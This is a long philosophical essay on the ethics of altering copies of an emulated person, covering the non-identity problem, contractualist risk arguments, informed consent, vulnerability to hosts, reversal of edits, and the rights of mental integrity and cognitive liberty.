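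Other philosophers say that creating someone can violate her rights even if it doesn't make her worse off. David Velleman holds that a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances, and that being glad to be alive doesn't waive it. James Woodward draws an analogy with an airline ticket agent who turns away a passenger because of his race. The plane crashes and kills everyone aboard. The refusal saved the passenger's life but still violated his rights. By this reasoning, an edit designed to make a copy easier to exploit could wrong her even if she wouldn't exist without it.

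Parfit doubts that a person's rights can explain why it was wrong to create them, because people who are glad to exist may waive those rights. He cites a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother was 14 when he was born, and he thought his life well worth living. An altered copy might say the same of her life, but her gladness is weaker evidence than his because the engineers could have edited her to feel it.

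The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further problem for appeals to rights. If it is wrong to create someone who will be a slave, then an enslaved couple who cannot escape also do wrong by having a child, which seems too harsh. One answer is that the wrong is exploitation, and the couple aren't exploiting anyone. This would distinguish a company that profits from running docile copies from a woman who starts her own copies under the mildest edit the law allows.

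Elizabeth Harman replies that causing someone to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease or disability, harms her even if her only alternative was not to exist. Seana Shiffrin makes the related point that a gold bar that falls from the sky as a gift harms the person it hits on the head, even if he ends up richer overall. On these views, an edit that leaves a copy chronically afraid harms her, but one that puts her off coffee doesn't. The edit that lets her turn away a sick child is harder to judge, because being less compassionate needn't feel bad to her. We can describe it as a loss only by comparing her with the woman she might have been, which is the comparison this approach was meant to avoid.

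### If she would have existed anyway

Most of the unstarted copies in our clan aren't in the same position as the girl's son. In *The Non-identity Problem and the Psychological Account of Personal Identity*, Blackshaw (2021) asks when an injury before or soon after birth determines who comes to exist. Psychological continuity can't answer this, because no memories or intentions link two alternative future people. Blackshaw proposes looking instead at the abilities that let people form memories, beliefs and desires. If an injury badly damages these abilities before any psychological connections exist, a different person will develop. A similar injury to an adult with many such connections probably won't change who she is.

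An unstarted copy has never lived, but her file already holds an adult's memories and character. She is much more like the adult in the respect that matters to Blackshaw. So if a regulator makes a small or medium edit to her file in the week before an operator was going to start it, she can reasonably say that she herself would otherwise have woken up unaltered.

An altered copy's complaint is then an ordinary one that needs no new theory of harm. Parfit imagines leaving broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. He has harmed her even though she didn't exist when he left it. Similarly, as Blackshaw notes, British law has since 1976 let a child sue people other than her mother for injuries they caused before she was born. The copy would still have to show that the edit left her worse off overall, after allowing for the protection it gave her.

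According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Heyd holds that people whose creation is still up to us have no moral status when we make the choice, even if we could have given the same person a better life. A good reason to reject this view is that it would allow an operator to cripple a stored woman on a whim and start her the next day, on the ground that the operator could have chosen never to run her.

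A government shouldn't be able to avoid an altered copy's complaint by changing the law. Suppose it bans unaltered copies, then tells her that nobody could legally have started her without the edit. But the government itself made the edit a condition of her existence. Bradley and Saad similarly argue that Emma's makers can hardly plead self-defence against a danger they knowingly created.

### An agreement made before the scan

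All the copies share a past self who could have agreed to alteration before she knew which copy she would be. Suppose she expects 1,000,000 copies and a 10% chance of an attack that destroys every identical copy. If engineers divided the copies into five equal variants, the attack would destroy only one variant, so each copy's risk of destruction would fall to 2%. But if the engineers altered all five variants, the edit might also give each copy a 1% chance of serious harm.

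| | All copies identical | Five altered variants |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the attack destroys a particular copy | 10% | 2% |
| Chance that the edit seriously harms her | 0% | 1% |
| Expected number destroyed | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected number seriously harmed by the edit | 0 | 10,000 |

If one of the five variants stayed unaltered, the last figure would be 8,000.

If a full, healthy life scores 10 and destruction scores 0, staying identical is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If serious harm reduces that score to 5, alteration is worth 0.98 × (0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5), or about 9.75. Even if serious harm were as bad as destruction, alteration would be worth about 9.70.

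So she has a good reason to agree if a successful edit doesn't make the copies' lives worse. If it made every life worse by more than about 0.77 points, she would do better to refuse. That could easily happen to a woman who values the trait the engineers want to remove. The calculation therefore supports a small, effective edit much more clearly than a large one.

If she won't be any of the copies, as many theories of identity imply, then asking which one she will be is odd. But she can still care about the people who will continue her life, and if she cares about them equally, the numbers stay the same.

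If nobody asked her, a regulator might argue that she would have agreed. Such hypothetical agreement is much weaker than actual consent. It shows at most that alteration was a good bet for someone with her values, and the regulator has had to guess those values. We rely on guesses like this for unconscious patients because we have no way to ask them. Here the regulator could ask the original woman, if she is alive, or start a copy and ask it.

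### The 10,000 copies who lose the gamble

A copy seriously harmed by the edit may not be satisfied to hear that the edit was a good bet. Under contractualism, the moral theory associated with T. M. Scanlon, an act is right only if we can justify it to each person, so we can't dismiss one person's large complaint by adding up small benefits to many others. Contractualists disagree about whether to judge a complaint by the risk the person faced beforehand (ex ante) or by what actually happens to them (ex post).

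Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, explains the dispute with a case from Johann Frick. A virus will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine saves them all but paralyses one of each child's legs. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so we expect about 1,000 deaths. An ex post contractualist chooses the first vaccine, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg, and some child is virtually certain to die under the second. Frick chooses the second. If we were treating only one child and cared only about her interests, we would take the 0.1% risk. The same reasoning applies to every child, so afterwards we could tell each of them that "we did what was in your own best interest".

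Frick's reasoning supports alteration in our example. Before the outcomes are known, each copy has better prospects with a 2% risk of destruction and a 1% risk of serious harm than with a 10% risk of destruction, and we could give this justification even to the 10,000.

The implications of ex post contractualism are less clear. In Frick's case both vaccines are certain to have victims, but if the copies stay identical, there is a 90% chance that nobody suffers, while alteration is almost certain to seriously harm somebody. If we discount complaints by the chance that anybody will have them, the complaint of copies harmed by alteration counts almost in full, and the complaint of copies destroyed because they were left identical counts at a tenth. We would then have to leave the clan identical, although this raises the expected number of deaths from 20,000 to 100,000. If we looked only at the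 worst outcome instead, someone might be destroyed under either policy, and under a theory that doesn't add up complaints, we couldn't use the 800,000 extra deaths to choose between them.

Another difficulty is that exact copies given the same edit may well react in the same way. The 1% risk might then be the chance that an edit harms all 200,000 copies of a variant. If the five edits fail independently, there is a 95% chance that nobody suffers serious harm and a 5% chance that at least 200,000 copies do. Each copy's risk is still 1%, and the expected number harmed is still 10,000. Yet the discounted ex post objection almost disappears, because there will probably be no harmed copy to raise it. It seems strange that this should make alteration easier to justify to any particular copy.

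Rüger gives a strong reason to distrust the ex ante approach as well. In Rüger's example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. We must let him shoot either at the ordinary box, killing Zeta, or at the others, disfiguring 25 people and lowering the value of each of their lives from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists should save Zeta. But if the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the ordinary one, each hostage has a slightly higher expected value if the villain shoots at that box (9.62 against 9.52), despite the 1 in 26 chance of death. Frick's view then implies that we should let the villain kill whoever is in it. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what we ought to do.

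The copies can be even harder to tell apart than the hostages. Suppose the edit will harm any copy given one of 10,000 particular jobs that require trusting strangers, and nobody has yet assigned the jobs. The files are identical, so no particular copy is already doomed in the way Zeta is. This makes the ex ante justification more convincing but also easy to abuse, because a regulator who could find out which jobs are dangerous would have a reason not to look. An honest agreement should require the regulator to look first and keep altered copies out of those jobs.

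Scanlon first took the ex post view but later changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's article. The philosopher Jussi Suikkanen proposes counting both the harms people actually suffer and the risks they have to live under. That seems right for the clan. The risks can justify the policy, but the copies it harms still have a claim to compensation. If each of the 990,000 unharmed copies paid $1,000 into a fund, each of the 10,000 harmed copies would receive $99,000. A woman deciding before the scan would have good reason to insist on such a fund, since she doesn't know who will need it.

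The ex ante argument also needs the copies to face roughly equal risks. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines routine risks that are unequal, where we can't divide the policy into identical gambles as Frick does. If the regulator already knows that the edit is riskier for surgeons than for accountants, it can't tell the surgeons that everyone took the same chance.

### Binding a future self

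Some psychiatric patients make self-binding directives, or Ulysses contracts, which are meant to override their own later objections. A woman with bipolar disorder might tell her doctors, while she is well, to admit her to hospital during her next manic episode even if she refuses. The case for following the directive is that her illness will have impaired her judgement when she refuses. She can also draw on her experience of earlier episodes when she writes the directive, and she can change it when she recovers.

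A psychiatric patient's self-binding directive authorizes treatment that she may refuse during an episode. An agreement to alter a copy before it first runs is easier to justify, because the copy isn't refusing anything yet. The agreement is closer to an ordinary advance directive, which tells doctors what to do if a patient is unconscious. But the person who signs it knows much less than the psychiatric patient does, because she has never been an altered copy. An altered copy also doesn't return to her old self, as the patient does when an episode ends. Self-binding directives are obeyed mainly because the patient isn't competent when she refuses, and that reason doesn't apply to a copy who wakes up unaltered and objects, since she is a competent adult. Whether she can withdraw the agreement at that point is a question about running copies.

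Bostrom and Shulman worry that people who change their own motives will fail to foresee the drawbacks, and that the new motives will then make them unwilling to change back. As one safeguard, they suggest that an earlier saved state of the person observe the effects of a modification and then approve or veto it, which is almost the reverse of a self-binding directive. For our clan, this would mean altering a few copies first and starting an unaltered one to judge the results.

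Such a trial would harm some copies. If the edit seriously harms 1% of copies independently, engineers would have to alter about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and on average they would harm three. A veto would protect the copies who hadn't yet started, but it would come too late for those already harmed. The trial therefore needs its own consent, which the woman could give before the scan if someone had explained the trial to her.

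### Consent that engineers have built in

Bostrom and Shulman also propose designing and treating digital minds so that those able to judge their own creation are likely to approve of it. This is a sensible test for an edit. An edit is clearly unacceptable if most of the altered copies would wish they had never been started.

Passing the test proves much less, because an operator can get copies to pass it either by giving them good lives or by editing them to approve of bad ones. Bostrom and Shulman recognize this danger, and think we should try not to make minds that would probably be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been made. Bradley and Saad make a similar point about Emma, whose makers could shape her until she agreed to constant surveillance. They regard such consent as morally objectionable if it depends on earlier deception and brainwashing.

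The mandate makes this a practical problem, because an edit that makes a copy more cautious about strangers might also make her more trusting of the regulator. One check would be to describe the altered life to an unaltered copy and ask whether she would accept it. Her refusal shouldn't always be decisive, because she might reject a harmless change out of attachment to her own tastes. But if altered copies approve of something that nearly every unaltered copy finds horrifying, the regulator should suspect that the edit produced the approval. An altered copy may also be glad to exist and still object to an edit she could have lived without.

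Operators can easily get consent without editing anyone, by choosing whom to copy. An employer could interview 1,000 volunteers, find the one who agrees to everything, and copy her a million times. Bostrom and Shulman warn that an unusually compliant person could in this way become "an enormous exploited underclass", because the market would reward her compliance. Even if she consented sincerely before the scan and every copy confirmed it, their agreement would reflect the opinion of one person, whom the employer chose because she held it.

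## Consent from a copy that is already running

A running copy can be asked whether she agrees to an edit, so nobody has to guess. But her agreement counts as consent only if she could have stopped the edit by refusing. If the mandate requires the edit whatever the harbour pilot answers, her agreement shows only that she doesn't mind or that she has given up arguing. Consent therefore matters most in a scheme that relies on volunteers, or in a mandate that lets some copies refuse.

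*Giving Consent to the Ineffable* (Villiger 2024) lists the five usual elements of valid consent in medical ethics. The patient must have the capacity to decide, her doctors must disclose the relevant facts, and she must understand them, choose voluntarily, and actually consent. Most of these are harder to satisfy if a change to the copy is random and even the engineers don't know what it will do.

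### What the engineers can tell her

A surgeon can tell a patient which operation he plans and what it usually does, but engineers planning a random edit can't tell a copy what the edit will do. They may not know even after the edit has been randomly selected, because they could know which numbers it changes without knowing what those numbers do. Patients in a randomised drug trial also agree before anyone knows which treatment they will get, but the researchers can describe each treatment in advance.

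The engineers could still tell the pilot how large the edit may be, which parts of her file it may touch, how likely it is to leave her vulnerable anyway, and what happened to the copies who went before her. If 3,000 copies had already had edits drawn in the same way, and none had been seriously harmed, the pilot's own risk of serious harm would probably be below 0.1% (with 95% confidence, if the harms are independent). The engineers could not give this estimate to the first copies they altered.

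Villiger discusses Smith and Sisti's proposal for fuller disclosure in psychedelic therapy, in which doctors warn patients that they may become more extroverted or more open to new ideas. Researchers can write that warning because they have seen many patients change in these ways. An honest warning about a random edit to a poorly understood mind would have to mention almost every trait the pilot has, which would hardly help her decide.

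Disclosure can also conflict with the purpose of the edit. If the engineers find out what they changed and tell her, an attacker who reads the record learns it too. A regulator would then have a security reason to withhold the fact she most wants to know. It could reasonably ask her to keep the details private, but refusing to tell her about changes to her own mind would mean asking her to trust it with much more than a patient entrusts to a surgeon.

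### Whether she can understand the choice

L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, imagines that Dracula offers you the chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have accepted say they love it and that you would have to become a vampire to understand why. You can't imagine whether you would like the life, because it is too unlike anything you have known. You also can't rely on your present tastes, because the change would replace them.

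Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you could learn only by having it and also changes what you care about most. Her main real-life example is having a child. If one of two lives begins with a transformative experience, you can't choose between them by comparing what each would be like.

A random edit fits this description only partly. In Paul's cases, people's values change because of what they discover, whereas engineers would change the pilot's values directly, and she might discover nothing. Paul's problem barely arises if the edit just puts her off coffee, because she already knows what it is like not to want a drink. Before a large random edit, the pilot would know less about what she was agreeing to than Dracula's guest, who knows that the offer involves drinking blood and avoiding the sun.

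Some philosophers reply to Paul that other people's testimony can make such a choice rational, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Testimony could be unusually good in a clan. Hearing from a copy who was identical to the pilot last week and has since had the same edit is about as close as the pilot can get to hearing from her own future self. But this works only if engineers give many copies the same edit. If they make every altered copy unique, which protects better against an attacker who steals copies at random, nobody will have lived with the edit the pilot is about to receive.

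Villiger argues that patients can consent to psychedelic therapy even though they can't imagine its effects. They know that their present condition is bad, and they can learn from research roughly how likely the treatment is to help. He cites a pooled analysis in which 57% of patients responded and 45% went into remission. He also cites studies at Johns Hopkins in which only 0.9% of 250 participants had negative symptoms after their sessions. Patients can use these figures instead of imagination, a substitution Paul calls "reflective replacement".

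Neither half of this argument helps the pilot much, because she isn't ill and nobody has the figures. She is more like another of Paul's examples, a saxophonist, blind from birth, who has built his life and music around hearing and touch. Surgery might give him sight, but it might also damage the life he values. Villiger contrasts him with severely depressed people who want to stop seeing the world as they do.

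The pilot's situation is arguably bad too, because an attack might destroy her. That gives her a reason to want protection, but unlike a depressed patient, she doesn't want her outlook to change. Villiger considers a similar case, people who take psychedelics to stop smoking. Many of them are not desperate to escape their present lives, so he suggests that they first try treatments with more predictable effects. By the same reasoning, a regulator should offer the pilot better locks and warnings about known swindles before offering her a random edit.

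Villiger also admits that his argument probably didn't apply to many people in the early trials, because those trials produced the figures it depends on. The first copies to volunteer would be in the same position. Paul suggests that people can instead make such choices in order to find out who they will become. A curious copy might well accept an edit for that reason, and it would be patronising to stop her. But that reason doesn't justify altering a copy who would rather not find out.

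Villiger has also argued more broadly that consent can be valid despite ignorance that no amount of research could remove, a view Fyfe and Lanphier discuss in *Autonomy Under Ignorance* (2025). This seems right if we separate two things consent does. It helps people choose what suits their values, and it gives others permission to do what would otherwise be a violation. A copy who says she knows nobody can predict the result of an edit, and accepts that, can permit it even though she can't tell whether it will suit her.

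A running copy's consent should cover only the risks she knew about. She might agree to lose any of her tastes but not her love for her daughter. The engineers could honestly accept that condition only if they knew which parts of the file to leave alone.

How much understanding we should require also depends on who benefits. Bradley and Saad point out that doctors need much stronger evidence of informed consent from someone giving a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment. Ordinary standards may be enough if the edit mainly protects the pilot, but her case is closer to the kidney donor's if it mainly protects the port where she works.

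### Her capacity, and who chooses the moment

Capacity is the easiest condition for the pilot to meet, because she is a competent adult. Some writers argue that nobody has the capacity to decide about a transformative treatment, since nobody can weigh the options. Villiger answers that any sensible theory of capacity must count most ordinary adults as able to decide most of the time, so the difficulty is a problem of understanding rather than capacity.

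But people's judgement varies with their circumstances, and whoever runs an emulated person can choose her circumstances. In Bradley and Saad's story about an emulation named Emma, the company that keeps editing her tests which states of mind suit which tasks. It finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant holiday. A company could run the same kind of test on the pilot to find the state in which she is most likely to agree to an edit.

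The company could also ask her more than once. Suppose her answer depends on her mood and the wording, and she has a 5% chance of agreeing each time. Whenever she refuses, the company reloads her saved state and tries again, and she remembers none of it. Within 60 attempts, there is a 95% chance that she agrees at least once. The company could then produce a genuine recording of a competent, well-informed woman saying yes. An attacker who practises on a stolen copy uses the same method. A recorded yes should therefore not count as evidence of consent unless an independent record shows how many times the company asked.

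### Pressure from whoever runs the hardware

Even a company that asks the pilot only once has enormous power over her. Anders Sandberg, as Chomanski quotes him, warns that anyone who can get into the computer running an emulated person could delete her or alter her mind. Emulated people depend for survival on hardware they may not control, and someone could copy them illegally without their knowledge. The pilot could consider these risks before refusing, even if no one threatens her.

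Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, analyses this dependence with a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another if three conditions hold:

1. She lacks something that she needs in order to flourish.
2. She can get it only from the other person.
3. The other person is free to withhold it.

If only one company will run the pilot, and it may switch her off when it likes, she meets all three conditions for vulnerability. Chomanski treats vulnerability as a matter of degree, with this as the extreme case. She becomes less vulnerable if more independent suppliers can give her what she needs, if she needs it less, or if the supplier has less freedom to refuse. An emulated person can't reduce her need for computing time, because she isn't awake without it. So for her consent to mean something, she must have other places to run, or there must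 be limits on what her host may do.

Adults often depend on other people for their lives, as airline passengers do. Chomanski thinks this is usually acceptable because they choose to and it is temporary. A copy never agreed to depend on her host, and her dependence may last as long as she does. He compares her to someone who was secretly given an implant before birth that lets a man alter her personality or kill her by remote control. This power would do her no harm if everyone were perfectly just, but in the real world her safety depends on the institutions that restrain him.

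In July 1973, a Michigan court held in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health* that a patient whom the state had committed to a mental hospital against his will could not give legally adequate consent to experimental psychosurgery, an operation on the brain meant to change behaviour. According to *The Devil's Advocate*, an article on the case, the man and his parents had signed a consent form for a project on treating "uncontrollable aggression". The court considered his competency, his knowledge and whether he had chosen voluntarily, and found no informed consent.

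The pilot's knowledge and freedom are also both in doubt, and a host has more power over an emulated person than a hospital has over a patient. But if we applied the ruling strictly, no copy who depends on a host could ever consent to an alteration, even one she wanted. That would protect her from a bad host by taking the decision away from her. It seems better to reduce her dependence first and then ask for her consent.

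Sandberg proposes giving emulated people strict privacy and either ownership or legal protection of the hardware they run on, since that hardware is in a sense their body. Encryption or tamper-resistant machines might help. Chomanski replies that the officials who enforced these rights would be no more trustworthy than those who host the emulations. He would rather let emulated people pay competing firms to protect them, or choose their citizenship, so that a firm or country that treated them badly would lose money.

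Competition would help a copy whose host bullies her, if she can afford to move. But if every host in the country has to carry out the same mandate, she can escape it only by leaving the country. She also can't be sure that her old host will delete its file of her when she goes. If it secretly keeps one, it can start another copy who remembers planning to leave but can't. Owning her own hardware doesn't solve this either, though it lets the pilot refuse without wondering whether she will wake up the next day.

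Pressure can also come from people who have no access to the machine. Bostrom and Shulman list employers, religious authorities, political movements, friends and family among those who might pressure someone to alter her own mind. In a clan that is 10,000 volunteers short of its target, the pilot's closest companions have a personal interest in her answer, and they know her well enough to be very persuasive. A secret ballot would protect her only until the edit takes place if her altered colleagues can then tell that she hasn't changed.

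### Approval after the edit

Suppose engineers alter the pilot without valid consent, and six months later she says she is glad they did. Her later approval doesn't make the edit consensual, just as a patient's thanks wouldn't entitle a surgeon to operate without asking. She may forgive the engineers, and she can validly ask them to leave her as she is now. That request matters a great deal if anyone proposes to undo the edit.

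It is less clear whether her approval shows that the edit was good for her, because the edit may have produced that approval. Bradley and Saad's story gives an extreme example. Emma's makers built her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers, so she isn't a copy of any one person. They attach stress, anxiety or fear to thoughts they don't want her to have, until she stops having them. They delete beliefs that might lead her to resist, such as the belief that humans would be wrong to dominate minds like hers. By the end she holds her new values deeply, and they feel authentic to her. Her makers have also given her an aversion to reflecting on those values.

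If we asked Emma whether she accepted what her makers had done, she might sincerely say yes. Bradley and Saad describe a "start-up problem" with relying on this answer. Her makers would need her consent to the process that engineers her consent, and that process has to begin before she has given it. Bradley and Saad add that her mind changes so much during the process that her agreement at one stage doesn't guarantee her agreement at another.

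They also consider Schwitzgebel and Garza's Sun Probe, an imaginary conscious spacecraft whose designers give it a joyful wish to dive into the sun, which it does. Whatever we think of designing such a mind, the pilot's case is different because she already has values, and engineers would have to replace some of them to make her glad to be altered.

A random edit has one advantage over what happens to Emma, which is that nobody chose it to win her approval. It may still make her more easygoing by accident, but it could just as easily make her harder to please. The advantage disappears if the engineers select edits by their results, as Emma's makers do when they work by trial and error and keep what gives them the answers they want. Suppose the engineers try 1,000 random edits and keep the 50 whose recipients are most grateful. Those may be the 50 best edits, or the 50 that make people most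 grateful whatever happens to them.

Suppose the engineers think an edit is equally likely to be harmless or harmful, judged by the values the pilot had before it. If the edit left her judgement intact, perhaps 90% of copies would approve of a harmless edit and 10% would approve of a harmful one, so her approval would make it 90% likely that the edit was harmless. But if the edit may also have weakened her judgement, so that 60% of copies approve even of harmful edits, her approval raises the probability that it was harmless only from 50% to 60%. Her disapproval would be better evidence, raising the probability that it was harmful from 50% to 80%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a regulator should take altered copies' complaints more seriously than their approval.

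A copy can also sincerely approve of a change for reasons that have little to do with its original purpose. Villiger cites interviews with people who took psychedelics to stop smoking, many of whom later said that stopping was among the least important results. They may have been right, but they were no longer judging the treatment by the purpose for which they had agreed to it. A copy who was altered to make her safer may likewise praise her new serenity without asking whether she is any safer.

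### Asking an earlier self

Bostrom and Shulman propose letting an earlier saved state approve or veto a change. This avoids the problem because the edit was never applied to the woman who judges it. They only outline the idea. For the pilot, it might work as follows.

1. On Monday, the pilot agrees to a trial, and an operator saves her state and pauses her.
2. The operator starts a second copy from that state. Engineers alter this trial copy, and she lives and works for three months.
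3. The operator restarts the pilot from Monday's state. She reads the records, watches the tests and talks to the trial copy for as long as she likes.
4. If the pilot approves, engineers make the same edit to her. If she vetoes it, she goes back to work unaltered.

The pilot can learn far more from the trial copy than from any description. She can see whether the copy still laughs at the same things and guides ships well. She can also ask the copy about matters that only the two of them would think important. For a random edit, this may be the closest anyone could get to informed consent.

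The trial copy bears any harm done in getting that information. She is a person, and she remembers Monday's conversation as well as the pilot does, so the agreement made then can cover both of them, but only if the woman who gave it knew that she might wake up as either one. If she would accept the trial only on the assumption that somebody else would be altered, she hasn't agreed to it.

A veto puts the trial copy in danger, because the operator may have planned to keep only one of the two women and the pilot has just rejected the other's mind. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg's suggestion that emulated people can have "partial deaths" that don't seem as bad as ordinary ones. In his example, someone risks her life, is destroyed, and comes back from a backup without the memories she made after it was saved. A woman who chose the risk and lost an afternoon might find this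 tolerable. But the trial copy would lose three months that nobody else has lived, along with whatever values the edit gave her. If she wants to go on living, stopping her means killing a competent adult because her earlier self dislikes the result.

So the veto should apply only to repeating the edit. The trial copy must be free to carry on as she is, and the regulator has to pay for her computing time. This makes the safeguard expensive. If engineers ran a separate trial of a different edit for each of 800,000 copies, the clan would gain 800,000 people.

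Altering the pilot first and starting her saved state only to judge the result would use no fewer resources, and it would be worse for security. If each of 800,000 judges then lived on unaltered, 1,000,000 of the clan's 1,800,000 members (56%) would have the old weakness, compared with 20% without the judges. Running one trial for each of five shared variants would use far fewer resources, but a handful of women would then be judging edits for people who have lived apart from them for years.

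The pilot may also judge badly. She hasn't lived the altered life, and Paul's argument implies that watching somebody else live it won't tell her what it is like. She might veto a harmless edit because the trial copy no longer cares for an old friend, or approve a harmful one whose effects take five years to appear. The trial copy has lived both lives, but she may not be able to compare them either. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science raises the possibility that people who go through a transformation lose access to what their earlier experiences were like.

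Agreement between the two women is much better evidence than either opinion alone. If both say that the trial copy panics in crowds, the edit has clearly done damage. If the trial copy's new indifference to music dismays the pilot but not the trial copy, their values differ. The pilot is entitled to refuse the edit for that reason, without having to prove that her own taste is better.

Whoever runs the trial could still rig it. The trial copy and the pilot were the same woman until three months ago, so the trial copy knows which appeals work on the pilot, and a host could coach her to use them. The host could also restart the pilot repeatedly from Monday's state until one approved. An operator with nothing to gain should therefore run the trial and record every start.

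Engineers could also divide a large edit into small steps and let the pilot stop or go on after each one. Villiger observes that people in psychotherapy change gradually and can reconsider after each stage, whereas a single psychedelic session may change someone in a way she can't easily reverse. But by the sixth step, the first five would have changed the mind the pilot was judging with, and she might approve every step and still end up as someone Monday's pilot would have rejected. Monday's pilot should therefore also have a say at the end, with all the difficulties just described.

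### Undoing an alteration

A promise to undo the edit whenever the pilot asks would make it easier for her to accept, because she would risk much less by trying it. But people who have lived with a change may not want to lose it, as doctors have found with devices implanted in the brain.

*Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) discusses research volunteers who agree to receive an implant and to have it removed when the study ends. Some come to depend on the implant and to experience it as part of themselves. In an interview study of nine people who used brain-computer interfaces, one participant said that a robotic arm "became my arm" on about the second day of training. A woman known as Patient R had an implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. After she lost it against her wishes, she described it as "a part of me" that "could never be replaced".

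Zhao and Lin think the volunteer's original consent can be valid, given what she could know at the time, and her consent to removal can still lose its authority once the device has become part of how she lives. She agreed to lose a piece of medical equipment, but surgeons now propose to remove something she experiences as part of herself. Doctors don't normally hold a competent patient to an advance directive after she has changed her mind, and Zhao and Lin see no reason to treat the volunteer differently.

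They propose that researchers ask for consent again as the volunteer's experience grows. The device should stay in place by default if it has become part of her, she wants to keep it and someone can maintain it, unless it poses a serious health risk that doctors can't manage. She shouldn't automatically lose the device when she leaves the study. The table adapts their occasions for asking again to the case of an altered copy.

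| When Zhao and Lin would ask an implant user again | An equivalent for an altered copy |
|---|---|
| Once she can control the device reliably | Once she is back at work and knows how the edit affects it |
| When she reports that it has changed her daily life or sense of self | When she notices a change in what she cares about |
| As the study nears its end, or every year in ordinary care | Before any planned reversal, and at regular intervals of her own time |
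| Whenever she says she wants to keep it or lose it | Whenever she asks to reverse the edit or to cancel a reversal |

The intervals between interviews have to be measured in Emma's own time because emulated people can run very fast. At one stage of Bradley and Saad's story, she lives through about 10 million years in just under two calendar years, so an interview every calendar year would be useless to her.

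Zhao and Lin acknowledge that researchers know little about the long-term effects of removing implants, and they limit their argument to devices that users have come to depend on or identify with. Their argument seems to apply at least as strongly to a copy who has lived with an edit for years. She has learned everything since then with the altered mind, and the edit is not a separate device that she could come to see as equipment.

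Suppose the pilot agrees to an edit that makes her slower to trust strangers, on condition that engineers undo it after two years. Two years later, she likes being careful and has made friends who like it too. On Zhao and Lin's reasoning, her original agreement was valid, but the engineers should not use it to force the reversal on her. The regulator promised her the option of reversing the edit, which she is free to decline.

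If she does want to go back, neither of the two ways to do it gives her quite what she hoped for. In the first, an operator stops her and restarts the state saved before the edit. The woman who wakes has her old trust in strangers but no memory of the two years since the edit. For the altered pilot this is at least a very large partial death, and on theories that require an unbroken life from one day to the next, it is death. By contrast, a surgeon who removes an implant leaves the patient alive with her memories.

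Engineers could instead reverse the edit in her present mind. Suppose they once raised a connection strength from 10 to 13, and two years of learning have since raised it to 17. Subtracting 3 gives 14, which is neither the old value nor the value it would have reached without the edit, because she would have learned different things had she not been altered. She would keep her memories, including those of distrusting people she may now trust easily. The reversal is a second alteration of a poorly understood mind, so it needs its own disclosure, trial and consent.

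With an emulation, unlike with an implant patient, an operator could start the saved state and let the altered pilot carry on as well, so that nobody's life ends. This wouldn't satisfy the altered pilot if she wants to be turned back into her old self. It would help most when a large edit may have replaced one person with another, because the woman in the saved state might then have no other way to continue. The two would have to divide the pilot's savings and job, and perhaps her marriage.

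The hardest case is an altered copy who refuses reversal because of the edit itself. Bostrom and Shulman warn that new motives may lead a copy to resist their removal. If an edit has accidentally made the pilot devoted to her host, she will sincerely refuse to lose her devotion. A regulator could move her to another host, show her recordings of her earlier self, let her talk to an unaltered copy and ask her again after a year. If she is competent and still refuses, forcing the reversal would mean altering her against her will a second time, or ending her. Leaving her alone seems the lesser wrong in most cases, although it leaves the first wrong uncorrected. The engineers can't count on correcting such an edit later, so they need to look for this effect in the trial.

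A right to reversal also means that fewer copies can refuse the edit. In the formula for the clan, an altered copy who gets her old weakness back counts the same as one whose edit failed. With a 20% limit on losses, if every edit works but 5% of the altered copies later reverse it, about a fifth fewer copies can refuse at the start than if none did.

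## What mental integrity and cognitive liberty protect

If engineers alter the harbour pilot without valid consent, she can object that they have violated her rights over her own mind. Legal writers discuss two such rights: mental integrity, which protects her from interference by others, and cognitive liberty, which lets her decide whether to alter her own mind. Both ideas arose in response to drugs and devices that act on living brains, so applying them to emulated people takes some argument.

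### Where the two ideas come from

The idea of cognitive liberty grew out of opposition to drug laws. In *On Cognitive Liberty*, an essay from around 2000, Richard Glen Boire argued that the American war on drugs was really a war on states of mind. He wanted the law to recognise a fundamental right to control one's own consciousness, and asked what rights people should have to use or avoid new mind-altering technologies.

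Boire imagined a law quite like the diversification mandate, under which every citizen must have a monthly injection of sedatives, on the "public health" grounds that sedated people are less violent and do repetitive work better. The police round up anyone who refuses, and doctors lobotomise them. Boire thought nobody would doubt that this law infringed cognitive freedom as well as physical freedom. The diversification mandate would also interfere with cognitive liberty. A defender could fairly say that it protects the copies themselves, whereas the sedatives mostly benefit everybody else, but that only bears on whether the government has a good enough reason to interfere.

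Boire also wrote that "cognitive liberty clearly cannot mean cognitive isolation." The idea needs limits, since talking to a friend can change someone's mind, or even her life.

In *Neuroethical Considerations*, Sententia (2004) applied the idea to technologies for improving cognition. Ienca (2021) recounts in *On Neurorights* that she called cognitive liberty the "necessary substrate for just about every other freedom". This seems right about the mandate, because an altered copy could still vote and speak freely, but engineers would have influenced what she wanted to say. Ienca also describes how the legal scholar Nita Farahany extended this approach to the parts of the American constitution that limit searches and forced self-incrimination. Farahany's work bears more on reading minds than on changing them, but a regulator would probably have to do both, because engineers can't find a copy's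 weaknesses without examining her.

In 2014, the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel pointed out a gap in criminal law. Cutting someone's hair without permission can be a crime, while deliberately causing mental suffering often isn't. They proposed a right to mental self-determination, which would protect people from a restaurant that spikes drinks with an appetite stimulant, for example. They thought it obvious that states mustn't manipulate people's desires and beliefs, and concluded that there must be a right against it.

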